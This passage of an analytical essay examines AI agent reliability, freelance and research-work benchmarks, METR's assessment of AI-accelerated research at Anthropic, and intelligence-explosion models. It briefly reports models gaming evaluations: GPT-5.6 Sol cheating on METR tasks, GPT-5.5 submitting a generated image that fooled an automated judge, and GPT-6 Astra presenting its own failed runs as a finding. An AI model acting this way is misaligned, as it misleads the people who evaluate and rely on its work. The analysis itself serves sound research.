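A failure rate per hour that falls with task length could mean that agents correct themselves as they work, but it could equally come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose every task has a constant failure rate, but half the tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half a half-life of sixteen. Average success is 45 percent on four-hour tasks and 36 percent on eight-hour tasks. With a single constant rate, it would have dropped from 45 to 20 percent. The smaller drop occurs without any self-correction, because the agent already fails nearly all the hard tasks by four hours and the extra length mainly adds failures on some of the easy ones.

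Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve like METR's is not enough to distinguish these explanations. If the 80 percent horizon is less than a quarter of the 50 percent horizon, as it is for the six newest models in the table, the failure rate within a task could be falling, constant or rising.

Tasks differ a lot in difficulty. According to METR, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across METR's data, 83 percent of the sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60 percent expected if attempts were independent.

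Repeated attempts also allow a better test of whether the failure rate is constant. If each task has its own constant failure rate, four successes in a row on a one-hour task are as likely as one success on an equally demanding four-hour task. The horizon for four straight successes should therefore be four times shorter than the horizon for one. In an analysis of METR's data that Zhao cites, it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Lengthening a task thus reduces the chance of success more than repeating it does, which suggests that agents fail at a higher rate as they go on, or that longer tasks are harder per minute.

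Zhao's own experiments support the same conclusion. They tested two openly available reasoning models on an artificial task whose steps a program could check. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the initial steps that the short and long versions shared. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the drop. Accuracy on a short task can therefore overstate how well a model will do the same steps inside a longer one.

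Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of 63 failed attempts and saw that newer models adapted to mistakes markedly better than older ones, which tended to repeat actions that didn't work. This is evidence that recovery has improved across model generations, but it doesn't support Ord's revised claim that failures become rarer as a task goes on.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on a much wider range of work than METR's software tasks do. Its 240 projects, mostly past work bought from freelancers, include animation, architecture, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

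An agent receives the client's brief and files. Human evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. They agree with each other more than 94 percent of the time. The index leaves out projects that require physical work or contact with other people, so it covers only the freelance work that is easiest to delegate as a self-contained project.

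The best agent completed 2.5 percent of the projects in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8 percent in mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported in November 2026 that Fable 5.2 completed 41.3 percent, sixteen times the best rate of thirteen months earlier. It listed Fable 5.1 at 17.9 percent and both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at about 21 percent.

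Some of the rise may have come from better equipment. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours per project and supplied more than thirty professional programs. It also added a second agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. The reviews helped because the agents doing the projects tended to overrate their work.

The time horizon was a poor guide to these results. The early Mythos Preview had a 50 percent horizon of about 17 hours in April 2026. If that had carried over to freelance work, such a model would have completed more than half the projects, but the best result in mid-2026 was 15.8 percent. The agents' success rate also stayed flat or rose slightly on projects that took people longer. Agents still couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they finished some digital art and coding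 projects in minutes that would take a person hours. On this work, the kind of skill a project needs matters more than how much time there is for something to go wrong.

### Work at a research organisation

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 of its own tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and graded the results by the standards it applies to staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average. Yet a manager would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision.

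An early error in a long task can spoil the work that follows. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A person who noticed the blank answers would have fixed the setting and started again.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six newer models in November. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On research tasks, models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people.

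A model can have a high average score and still rarely get everything right. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ranked Fable 5 first on 91 complicated office tasks by the share of criteria it met, but the model met all the criteria on only 3 percent of the tasks. Multiplication alone can produce a gap this large, since a model that meets each of eight independent criteria 65 percent of the time meets all eight about 3 percent of the time. The last gap can also close quickly. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from a test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and it now partly automates that step.

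### Time saved and time lost

Partly correct work can take more time than it saves. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks from software projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The tools slowed the programmers down by 19 percent, although they believed afterwards that AI had made them faster. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* cites this slowdown. The trial is a weak guide to late 2026, because the best models at the time of the trial had a 50 percent horizon of about an hour, and people who know a project well have the least to gain from help.

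A simple calculation shows why a higher success rate matters even when it is far from perfect. Suppose an agent's work is acceptable with probability p, and checking it takes a fraction c of the time the whole job would take a person. If the person redoes every failed job from scratch, the average share of time saved is

p − c

If an agent succeeds 2.5 percent of the time, giving it a job saves time only if checking the result takes less than a fortieth as long as doing the job. At 41.3 percent, checking can take up to about two fifths as long. An agent can therefore become useful well before it is reliable, if someone can recognise bad work quickly.

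### Checking, undoing and retrying

Software errors accumulate as misplaced atoms do, but they are usually much easier to correct. A carbon unit bonded to the wrong site may ruin the structure, while a programmer can restore an earlier version of a file in seconds. At one uncorrected error per million lines, the chance that all 17 million lines of code in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis were right would have been about one in 24 million. The proof succeeded because Lean rejects faulty steps, so the model could try again.

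Retries help less when the same task keeps defeating the same model. On tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on a third, always fails on a third and has mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, its overall success rate is 50 percent. Four independent attempts at that rate would succeed at least once 94 percent of the time, but here they would do so only 65 percent of the time, and more attempts could not raise that above 67 percent.

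The checker also has to be reliable. METR couldn't settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. Metavert reports an estimate of 11 hours if those attempts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. On a freelance architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, and a crude 3D model that didn't match it. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that could open such files, but it accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25 percent.

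People need time to check work carefully, and long attempts cost money. The Center for AI Safety capped spending on Fable 5 at $150 per project, so two attempts at the cap would cost more than the median freelancer's fee of $200. An agent also has to get some actions right the first time, as an assembler would, because mistakes such as sending a client the wrong figures or paying the wrong supplier can't be undone.

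## Whether AI can speed up its own development

The boldest forecasts for molecular manufacturing and for AI both depend on a feedback loop, in which assemblers build more assemblers or AI models do the research that produces better AI models. The assembler loop never started. AI already does much of the research at the companies that develop it, and the pace of progress at one of them has roughly doubled, but this doesn't yet show that the loop can sustain itself.

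### Machines that copy themselves

If one machine copies itself in an hour and every copy does the same, there are 2^n machines after n hours, which makes 1,024 after ten hours and nearly 17 million after a day. Drexler's 1986 assembler, with a billion atoms and a copying time of 1,000 seconds, would multiply faster. A billion carbon atoms weigh about 2 × 10^−17 kilograms, so a single assembler would become a kilogram of assemblers after 55 or 56 doublings, which would take about fifteen and a half hours. This arithmetic explains why people expected so much from the first assembler and why Bill Joy feared it.

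Exponential growth depends on the machine making all of its own parts. Suppose it can make 999 of its 1,000 parts, and an outside factory supplies the last one at 100 a day. The number of machines then grows by at most 100 a day, however fast they work, so growth becomes linear instead of exponential.

Living cells meet the condition, and bacteria in a fresh flask multiply exponentially until their food runs short. No artificial assembler has come close to meeting it, so exponential growth in their number never began. The longest piece of carbon anyone has built by mechanosynthesis has four atoms, and it isn't a part of the microscope that placed it. The same condition applies to the later nanofactory design, which is supposed to make the parts for a second factory.

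A computer can easily copy an AI model's file, but every copy needs chips to run on, so the supply of computing power limits how fast the number of copies can grow. The copies are also no more capable than the original. AI forecasters therefore rely on a different loop, in which the copies do research that makes the next model more capable or cheaper to run. Unlike copying a machine, which stays equally easy however many copies are made, research usually gets harder as discoveries in a field accumulate.

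### When one gain pays for the next

Moore's law continued because chip companies kept adding researchers. For AI to sustain its own development, better AI would have to do the extra research. Progress accelerates only if each gain in ability adds more research output than the next gain requires.

Economists express this with a return parameter, r. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and measure the workforce by how much research it can do. When the total amount of research done so far doubles, the workforce doubles r times. If r is 1, the next step takes twice as much work but there are twice as many workers, so it takes the same time as the last one. In general, each doubling of the workforce takes

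2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the doubling before it. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 years | 16 years | Growth fades |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 7.6 months | Growth accelerates |
| 1.9 | 8.6 months | 3.2 months | Growth accelerates quickly |

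When r is above 1, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in a finite time, about nine years for r = 1.2 and three and a half years for r = 1.9, though in reality something else would stop the process first.

The values 1.2 and 1.9 are the lowest and highest of the central estimates of r that Ho and Whitfill obtained from historical data on three subfields of AI research, as reported in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Chan and colleagues, who include academics and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, stress that the data are limited and the models stylised. They also say that productivity gains from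 automation have not yet reached the level that would trigger an intelligence explosion.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) splits the condition in two. AI can improve in efficiency, by getting more research out of each chip on tasks it already does, or in capability, by learning to do more of the tasks. Each kind of improvement has its own return, and both returns must exceed 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people slow the research as a whole, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

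The tasks left to people play the part of the one component that the self-copying machine has to buy. If AI can do a share a of the tasks, unlimited AI labour raises research output by at most a factor of

(1 − a)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ describes how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, AI that does half the tasks can raise output about sixfold, and AI that does 90 percent can raise it about 370-fold. If nothing can make up for a neglected task, σ is zero and the limits are only twofold and tenfold. People can still be a bottleneck when they do a tenth of the work, but it matters a great deal how strict the bottleneck is.

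Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Progress accelerates without limit in 49 percent of his simulations, which is too close to even odds to be informative. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80 percent of simulations, which is a more useful result.

### Experiments need chips as well as ideas

Tadepalli's model counts only the computing power that runs the automated researchers. AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and without it, extra ideas are of little use.

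*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how far research labour can replace computing power, using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In its baseline model the two are strong substitutes, so smarter or more numerous researchers could make do with fewer chips. In a second model, which assumes that experiments grow with the size of frontier AI systems, extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra chips. The data support both results, so the answer depends on how large an experiment must be to be useful.

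Researchers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones. If AI gets better at such predictions, experiments won't need to grow with the models. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed and want more data. They also point out that some training runs currently take three months or more. If each new generation required a three-month run and had to learn from the one before, there could be at most four generations a year, however fast the researchers thought. Developers can partly avoid this limit by repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training.

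### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees spent eleven weeks at the company. METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the staff did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

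METR concludes that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores since October 2025 have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

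METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the first speed-up in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". People at Anthropic also still do some of the development work.

Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Partway through, it also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, which might have shown whether capabilities research was getting a bigger share. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It was open about what it had to leave out, and disclosed that one team member had declined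 a job offer from Anthropic. I would still give METR's judgement a good deal of weight, but others can't reproduce it.

### Anthropic's threshold

Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). To meet the threshold, the company has to "observe or expect" capabilities improving twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as in its best extended period without such help. It must also be plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the pace, a year would bring an 81-fold gain,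 the same as two normal years.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the prospectus. On 2 November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it wrote that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. According to the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, that model had probably not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the documentation concerns a single model, while the prospectus concerns where the research is heading. Anthropic's announcement is therefore largely a forecast, and the company didn't say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

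One sensible reason to allow forecasts is that benchmark scores show a speed-up only after the research behind it has happened. Anthropic admits that it has previously recognized an acceleration only in hindsight. Its August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, although Zinner says most of the researchers involved leaned the other way. Measurement intervals as wide as 1.5 to 2.8 are too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

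### How much faster the researchers would have to work

Doubling the overall pace takes far more than doubling the researchers' speed. In Anthropic's example, if computing power still triples in a year, better algorithms have to supply a further 27-fold gain, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Researchers also need chips for experiments, and if labour and chips matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labour. Tripling output on the same chips then takes nine times as much labour.

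In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons this way and gets a range of four to nine. She raises it to perhaps ten because several months of AI-accelerated progress have used up some of the easier ideas. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about twelve times as productive.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Cotra calls her own figure very uncertain and people judge their own speed badly. In the early-2025 trial described earlier, programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. METR (2026) criticised the sample size and framing of an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff, and also cited the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

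Figures on the use of AI are firmer, but they don't directly measure how much it speeds up development. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of Anthropic's approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026. However, more code doesn't mean proportionally more progress. One commenter on a model by METR's Thomas Kwa calculates that if half the job isn't coding and can't be sped up, useful code output can at most double.

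OpenAI and Google say they use AI in nearly all of their technical work, but Chan and colleagues cite no measured speed-up from either. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers together is the closest thing to a measurement outside Anthropic, but it comes from benchmark scores, which can't show how much of the gain is due to AI.

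### A running loop or a one-time gain

Suppose AI made every researcher ten times as productive and then got no better at research. Progress would speed up sharply, then slow towards its old pace as ideas became harder to find, though AI would remain more advanced than it would have been without the boost. This is because in Tadepalli's equations, as in most models of this kind, the long-run rate of progress depends on how fast research effort grows rather than how large it is.

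Several recent gains look as if they can happen only once. Developers can move computing power into reinforcement learning only until it has most of the budget, and the share of code written by AI can't rise above 100 percent. The published scores also fit fairly well with a single jump at the first Mythos model. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out, since adding them raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9, but that change is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure.

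The better argument for a feedback loop is that the faster pace has lasted about a year. Cotra points out that AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold progress at a higher rate, because the human workforce is growing no faster than before. According to Lorica, METR also saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Forecasters had expected a smaller speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

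AI is probably helping to produce better AI at Anthropic, whereas no assembler has ever helped to produce better assemblers. But this doesn't mean the return is above 1, because Anthropic keeps buying chips and hiring people, and that outside help can sustain a faster pace for a long time even if the return is below 1. METR's main estimate also can't show whether the pace was still rising at the end of the period, because it compares two average rates.

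Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about a self-sustaining acceleration, more than all the other inputs together. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. METR saw Anthropic's internal estimates of algorithmic progress, but the company redacted them along with other evidence.

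## Observations that would show a barrier met or passed

Optimists and sceptics about AI mostly agree on past measurements but disagree about what comes next. New results could settle much of the dispute, but only if both sides say beforehand which results would count against them. Otherwise optimists can blame any slowdown on a temporary shortage, and sceptics can dismiss any advance as a one-off.

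### A test for each barrier

| Possible barrier | If AI progress had met it | If AI progress had passed it | Where it would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Training computing power grows less than twofold a year, and capability growth slows with it | Capability keeps its pace for a year after growth in computing power slows | Epoch AI's data on chips and training runs, company accounts |
| Training method | Computing power still grows at least threefold a year, but the time horizon takes over 258 days to double at three or more developers | The horizon still doubles within 158 days a year after reinforcement learning stops gaining budget share | METR's time horizon, Epoch Capabilities Index |
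| Reliability | The 50% horizon keeps doubling while the 80% horizon stays flat for a year | The 50% horizon is less than three times the 80% horizon | METR's two horizons, share of tasks done without any error |
| Transfer to real work | The Remote Labor Index rises by under 5 points in a year while benchmark scores keep climbing | Agents complete over 80% of its projects and meet Epoch AI's employee standard on most tasks | Remote Labor Index, Epoch AI's tests on its own work |
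| Research loop | The pace falls back towards its old rate although AI does most of the research | The pace doubles again without faster growth in chips or staff | METR's company assessments, index scores by developer |

The cut-offs are judgements based on the following figures. A doubling time of 258 days would mean progress at half the present pace, and 158 days is the upper end of METR's interval for the present doubling time. An agent with a constant failure rate would have a 50 percent horizon about three times its 80 percent horizon, but for recent models the ratio has been between four and ten. Results that fall between the two middle columns don't show whether a barrier has been met or passed. AI could easily pass one barrier and still be held up by another.

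Two of the tests have weaknesses. Developers don't publish the share of their budgets that goes to reinforcement learning, so outsiders would have to estimate when it stops rising. The reliability test depends on how METR fits its curve. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), reasonable alternatives lower recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and raise their 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. Together, the largest of these changes would reduce a ratio of six between the two horizons to about two, and the barrier would seem to have been passed without any model improving. Counting the tasks that a model completes without any error is a safer test.

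### Telling a barrier from a shortage

If gains shrink at several developers while inputs keep growing, the cause is the method, but it is money or supply if gains fall only when inputs do. A disappointing model from one developer is weak evidence of a barrier, since a botched training run could explain it.

It helps to know how much progress should slow when inputs do. Tadepalli uses an estimate that 46 percent of the growth in time horizons comes from better algorithms and the rest from computing power. On that basis

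new growth rate = present growth rate × (0.54c + 0.46a)

where c and a are the growth rates of computing power and algorithms as fractions of their present rates. Suppose training computing power grows 2.2-fold a year instead of fivefold, which is half the rate on a logarithmic scale. If algorithms keep improving as before, the horizon's growth rate falls by 27 percent and its doubling time lengthens from 129 to 177 days. But researchers also need chips for experiments, so algorithms may slow too. If they slow as much as computing power does, the doubling time becomes 258 days. A shortage alone could therefore explain a doubling time of up to 258 days after such a cut. A longer one, or a clear slowdown with no cut in inputs, would point to the method.

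Chip rental prices can help distinguish a shortage of chips from a loss of interest among customers or investors. Prices rise when chips are scarce, as they did in early 2026, and would fall if interest had dropped. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore's remark that his law had become more or less self-fulfilling, because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep to it. Spending on AI may depend on expectations in the same way, so a loss of confidence could slow progress even without a technical obstacle.

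A forecaster who applied this rule to pre-training in late 2024, when budgets were still growing, would have correctly blamed the method but missed the reasoning models already on sale. Forecasters need to run the test on the envelope curve across methods as well as on the current method.

A flat public record can also mean that developers are keeping their best models to themselves.

### How long a slowdown takes to show

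Suppose the time horizon doubles g times a year and that rate suddenly halves. After t years the horizon is gt/2 doublings below the old trend. If individual models typically lie s doublings above or below the trend, the gap reaches two standard deviations after

4s / g

years. With three doublings a year and a scatter of half a doubling, that takes eight months.

The real scatter can be worked out from published figures. Ge and colleagues cite an R² of 0.98 for METR's original trend, meaning that the line accounts for 98 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. This sounds like almost no scatter, but the total includes six years of growth. The scatter is

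s = g × d × √((1 − R²)/R²)

where d is the standard deviation of the release dates. For the eleven record-setting models from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, d is 1.9 years, and g was then 1.76 doublings a year. That gives 0.48 doublings, so the assumed half was about right.

Other measures are noisier. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports an R² of 0.88 for the 80 percent horizon and 0.98 for the computing power used to train frontier models. The table uses the same formula for both. This assumes that release dates in the first series were as spread out as those of the record-setters, and that dates in the second were spread evenly from 2010 to 2024. For Claude Opus 4.6 and the Epoch Capabilities Index, the table's scatter values come from the width of the published intervals.

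| Measure | Scatter, in doublings | Time until halved growth shows |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, record-setting models | 0.48 | 8 months |
| 50% horizon near the top of the old suite, as for Opus 4.6 | 0.93 | 16 months |
| 80% horizon | About 1.2 | About 20 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, measurement error only | 0.3 | 5 months |
| Computing power of training runs | About 1.3 | About 28 months |

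The index looks quickest, but its figure leaves out real differences between models. If those differences double the variation, detection takes about seven months. Quarterly figures on chip sales and spending would probably reveal a slowdown in inputs much earlier than training runs would.

These times are also correct only if forecasters know the old trend exactly. METR's interval of 104 to 158 days for the doubling time leaves the slope uncertain by about 0.3 doublings a year. If the data behind the trend centre on a date one year before the slowdown, this uncertainty lengthens eight months to about fourteen and sixteen months to about twenty-one.

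Testing more models helps only a little, because those released soon after a slowdown are barely below the trend line. Six independent measurements a year would shorten the eight months only to a little over seven. More measurements also bring more false alarms. Even if nothing has changed, one model in 44 will fall two or more standard deviations below the trend by chance, so with six models a year there is a 13 percent chance of at least one such result. Two or three low readings in a row are much better evidence of a slowdown than a single one.

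The speed-up that began with reasoning models in September 2024 gives a rough check on this arithmetic. Growth rose from about 1.8 to 2.8 doublings a year, and by the same reasoning the change should have stood out after about eleven months. METR noted after six months, in March 2025, that progress might have accelerated, but only six data points supported the faster estimate, according to *METR Time Horizons* (2026). That August, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. Epoch AI published its formal comparison of curves in April 2026, nineteen months after the speed-up began.

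A bend in the time-horizon trend can also come from the tasks used to measure it. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should get harder at the same rate as the present ones. If difficulty rises unusually steeply between, say, 30 and 100 hours, horizons will seem to stall there even if models improve as fast as ever. Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting each model's estimated ability directly, which on the old suite gives almost the same picture as METR's chart. If the two plots diverge, the tasks are the more likely cause of the bend.

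The fairest way to test a trend is to fix the curve before new models are released. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) fits a trend to earlier models, compares it with later ones, and leaves out any model whose horizon exceeds 16 hours. This cut-off removes unreliable figures, but also the models that would show the trend continuing.

### The same tests applied to older technologies

Clock speeds had been doubling about every two years. At that pace, they would have risen from 1.5 GHz in 2000 to about 8.5 GHz in 2005, but the fastest desktop processors that year ran at 3.8 GHz. The shortfall was more than one doubling, so with a scatter of half a doubling, the test would have detected the slowdown in 2005. It would also have identified the right cause, since chipmakers were still spending heavily and transistor counts were still rising. But Intel had already announced its move to several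 cores in 2004, and the supply voltage had nearly stopped falling by then, so anyone watching the voltage could have recognized the slowdown without the curve.

The aircraft speed record rose by about 129 mph a year between 1955 and 1965. Records arrive in jumps, and the 1956 jump was 310 mph, so 300 mph is a reasonable estimate of the scatter. If progress had halted completely in 1965, the gap would have reached 600 mph, twice the scatter, by about 1970, and the test would have correctly detected the halt. The cause would have been harder to identify. A rocket plane had flown twice as fast in 1967, so no law of nature prevented faster flight. An outsider could have seen that nobody was ordering a faster aircraft, but might not have known why, because the satellites replacing fast spy planes were secret.

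There was no series of measurements for mechanosynthesis, so nobody could have run the curve test. The test on inputs would have been inconclusive, correctly, because very little money had gone into the field. People who took the lack of an assembler in 2015 as proof of a physical barrier were claiming more than the evidence supported, as were those who blamed only the funding. Milestones would have worked better, because Philip Moriarty's strict definition of mechanosynthesis and his seven-step sequence were specific enough to check against the experiments of 2025 and 2026. The barriers of scale, speed and error rate remain untested.

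The curve test gets two of the three cases right, but not until one to five years after the trend broke. It can't be used for a technology that nobody has built yet.

### What forecasters said would change their minds

Some forecasters have published such criteria for AI, or predictions definite enough to serve as criteria.

| Source and date | Criterion or prediction | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
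| Greenblatt, August 2025 | Very fast progress might have meant an 8-hour horizon by then | GPT-5 had reached 2 h 17 min; Opus 4.6 passed 8 hours in February 2026 |
| Kokotajlo, in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, December 2025 | AI revenue growing fourfold or more in 2026 would point to shorter timelines, twofold or less to longer ones | Up 3.5-fold at OpenAI and Anthropic between January and August |
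| Cotra, January 2026 | Longest horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026, probably between 15 and 40 | 17.4 hours in April, already beyond what the old suite measures reliably |
| *METR Time Horizons*, early 2026 | Slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes a large share of computing power | No slowdown visible by November |
| Ge and colleagues, February 2026 | Reasoning ability passes its midpoint on 6 June 2026 | Open until 2027 |
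| Sarma and colleagues, 2026 | Rethink long timelines if AI completes multiweek software projects alone, or automates over half of AI research | At Anthropic, AI did 26% of research and development work with only high-level supervision in August |
| Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 | Open |

Kokotajlo's revenue criterion is the best constructed because it defines which results would change his view in each direction and which would leave it unchanged. It is also close to being met. At their January-to-August pace, the two companies would have reached a fourfold rise within about another month. He also said his timelines would shorten if the horizon trend kept its pace, though he thought it more likely than not that the trend would slow within a year or two.

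Greenblatt's marker shows how much a deadline matters. He reasonably counted the lack of an 8-hour horizon as evidence against the fastest scenarios, but a model passed that mark six months later. The problem with Cotra's forecast is that the suite it refers to can no longer measure the best models by the time the forecast comes due. Anyone who writes such a forecast now should also say which measure will replace the present one if that happens again.

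Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress is a poor test here, because the company can meet it with a forecast that later proves wrong. Sarma and colleagues also warn against treating indicators as automatic trip wires. AI has already crossed several thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and no single one changed policy dramatically. That is a good reason to keep tests of a forecast separate from triggers for government action.

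### Tests that both sides could accept

Optimists and sceptics agree that curves should be judged on data they were not fitted to. Ge and colleagues ask for this, and Epoch AI does it. Their clearest disagreement can be tested in June 2027. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 129 days, it will be seven times as long then as it was in June 2026. The model in which base and reasoning abilities both level off allows less than a fourfold rise, and probably not much more than a doubling. A twofold and a sevenfold rise differ by almost two doublings, which should show even on a noisy test suite, provided it has enough long tasks.

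Tests of judgement also matter to both sides. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models did badly on them. Besides designing evaluations, the models had to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. The result matters to Kokotajlo and his colleagues because, in their forecasting model, once AI has automated coding, further acceleration depends mainly on research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions and experiments. A sensible threshold would be METR's staff adopting several AI-designed evaluations.

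Both sides also want measurements from real work. Kokotajlo would rather extrapolate AI's speedup of programmers than METR's time horizons, if anyone had measured that speedup every six months. Naam, who thinks the famous charts mislead, compares them with the time horizons that OpenAI and Google measure on their own work. At 80 percent reliability, the horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

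If that ratio stays at 33, which is about five doublings, real work would follow the benchmarks with a delay of 21 months at the present pace. If the ratio keeps growing, progress on benchmarks isn't fully carrying over to real work. Naam found growth over only four months, which is too short to tell a trend from noise. If both companies keep publishing readings, there should be enough by late 2027 to tell whether the ratio is growing.

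The research loop has no such shared test yet. Cotra wrote in November 2026 that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, so that extrapolation will have proved right or wrong by the end of 2027. Finding out sooner would require data that only the developers have, and METR could not publish most of the evidence that persuaded it. Sarma and colleagues recommend that developers track how much of their research AI does, in a standard format that they could share. They expect companies to hesitate because the first to publish might help its competitors or attract regulators. Until the companies agree on a format, outsiders will have to judge the loop by the models it produces, usually months after the research was done.
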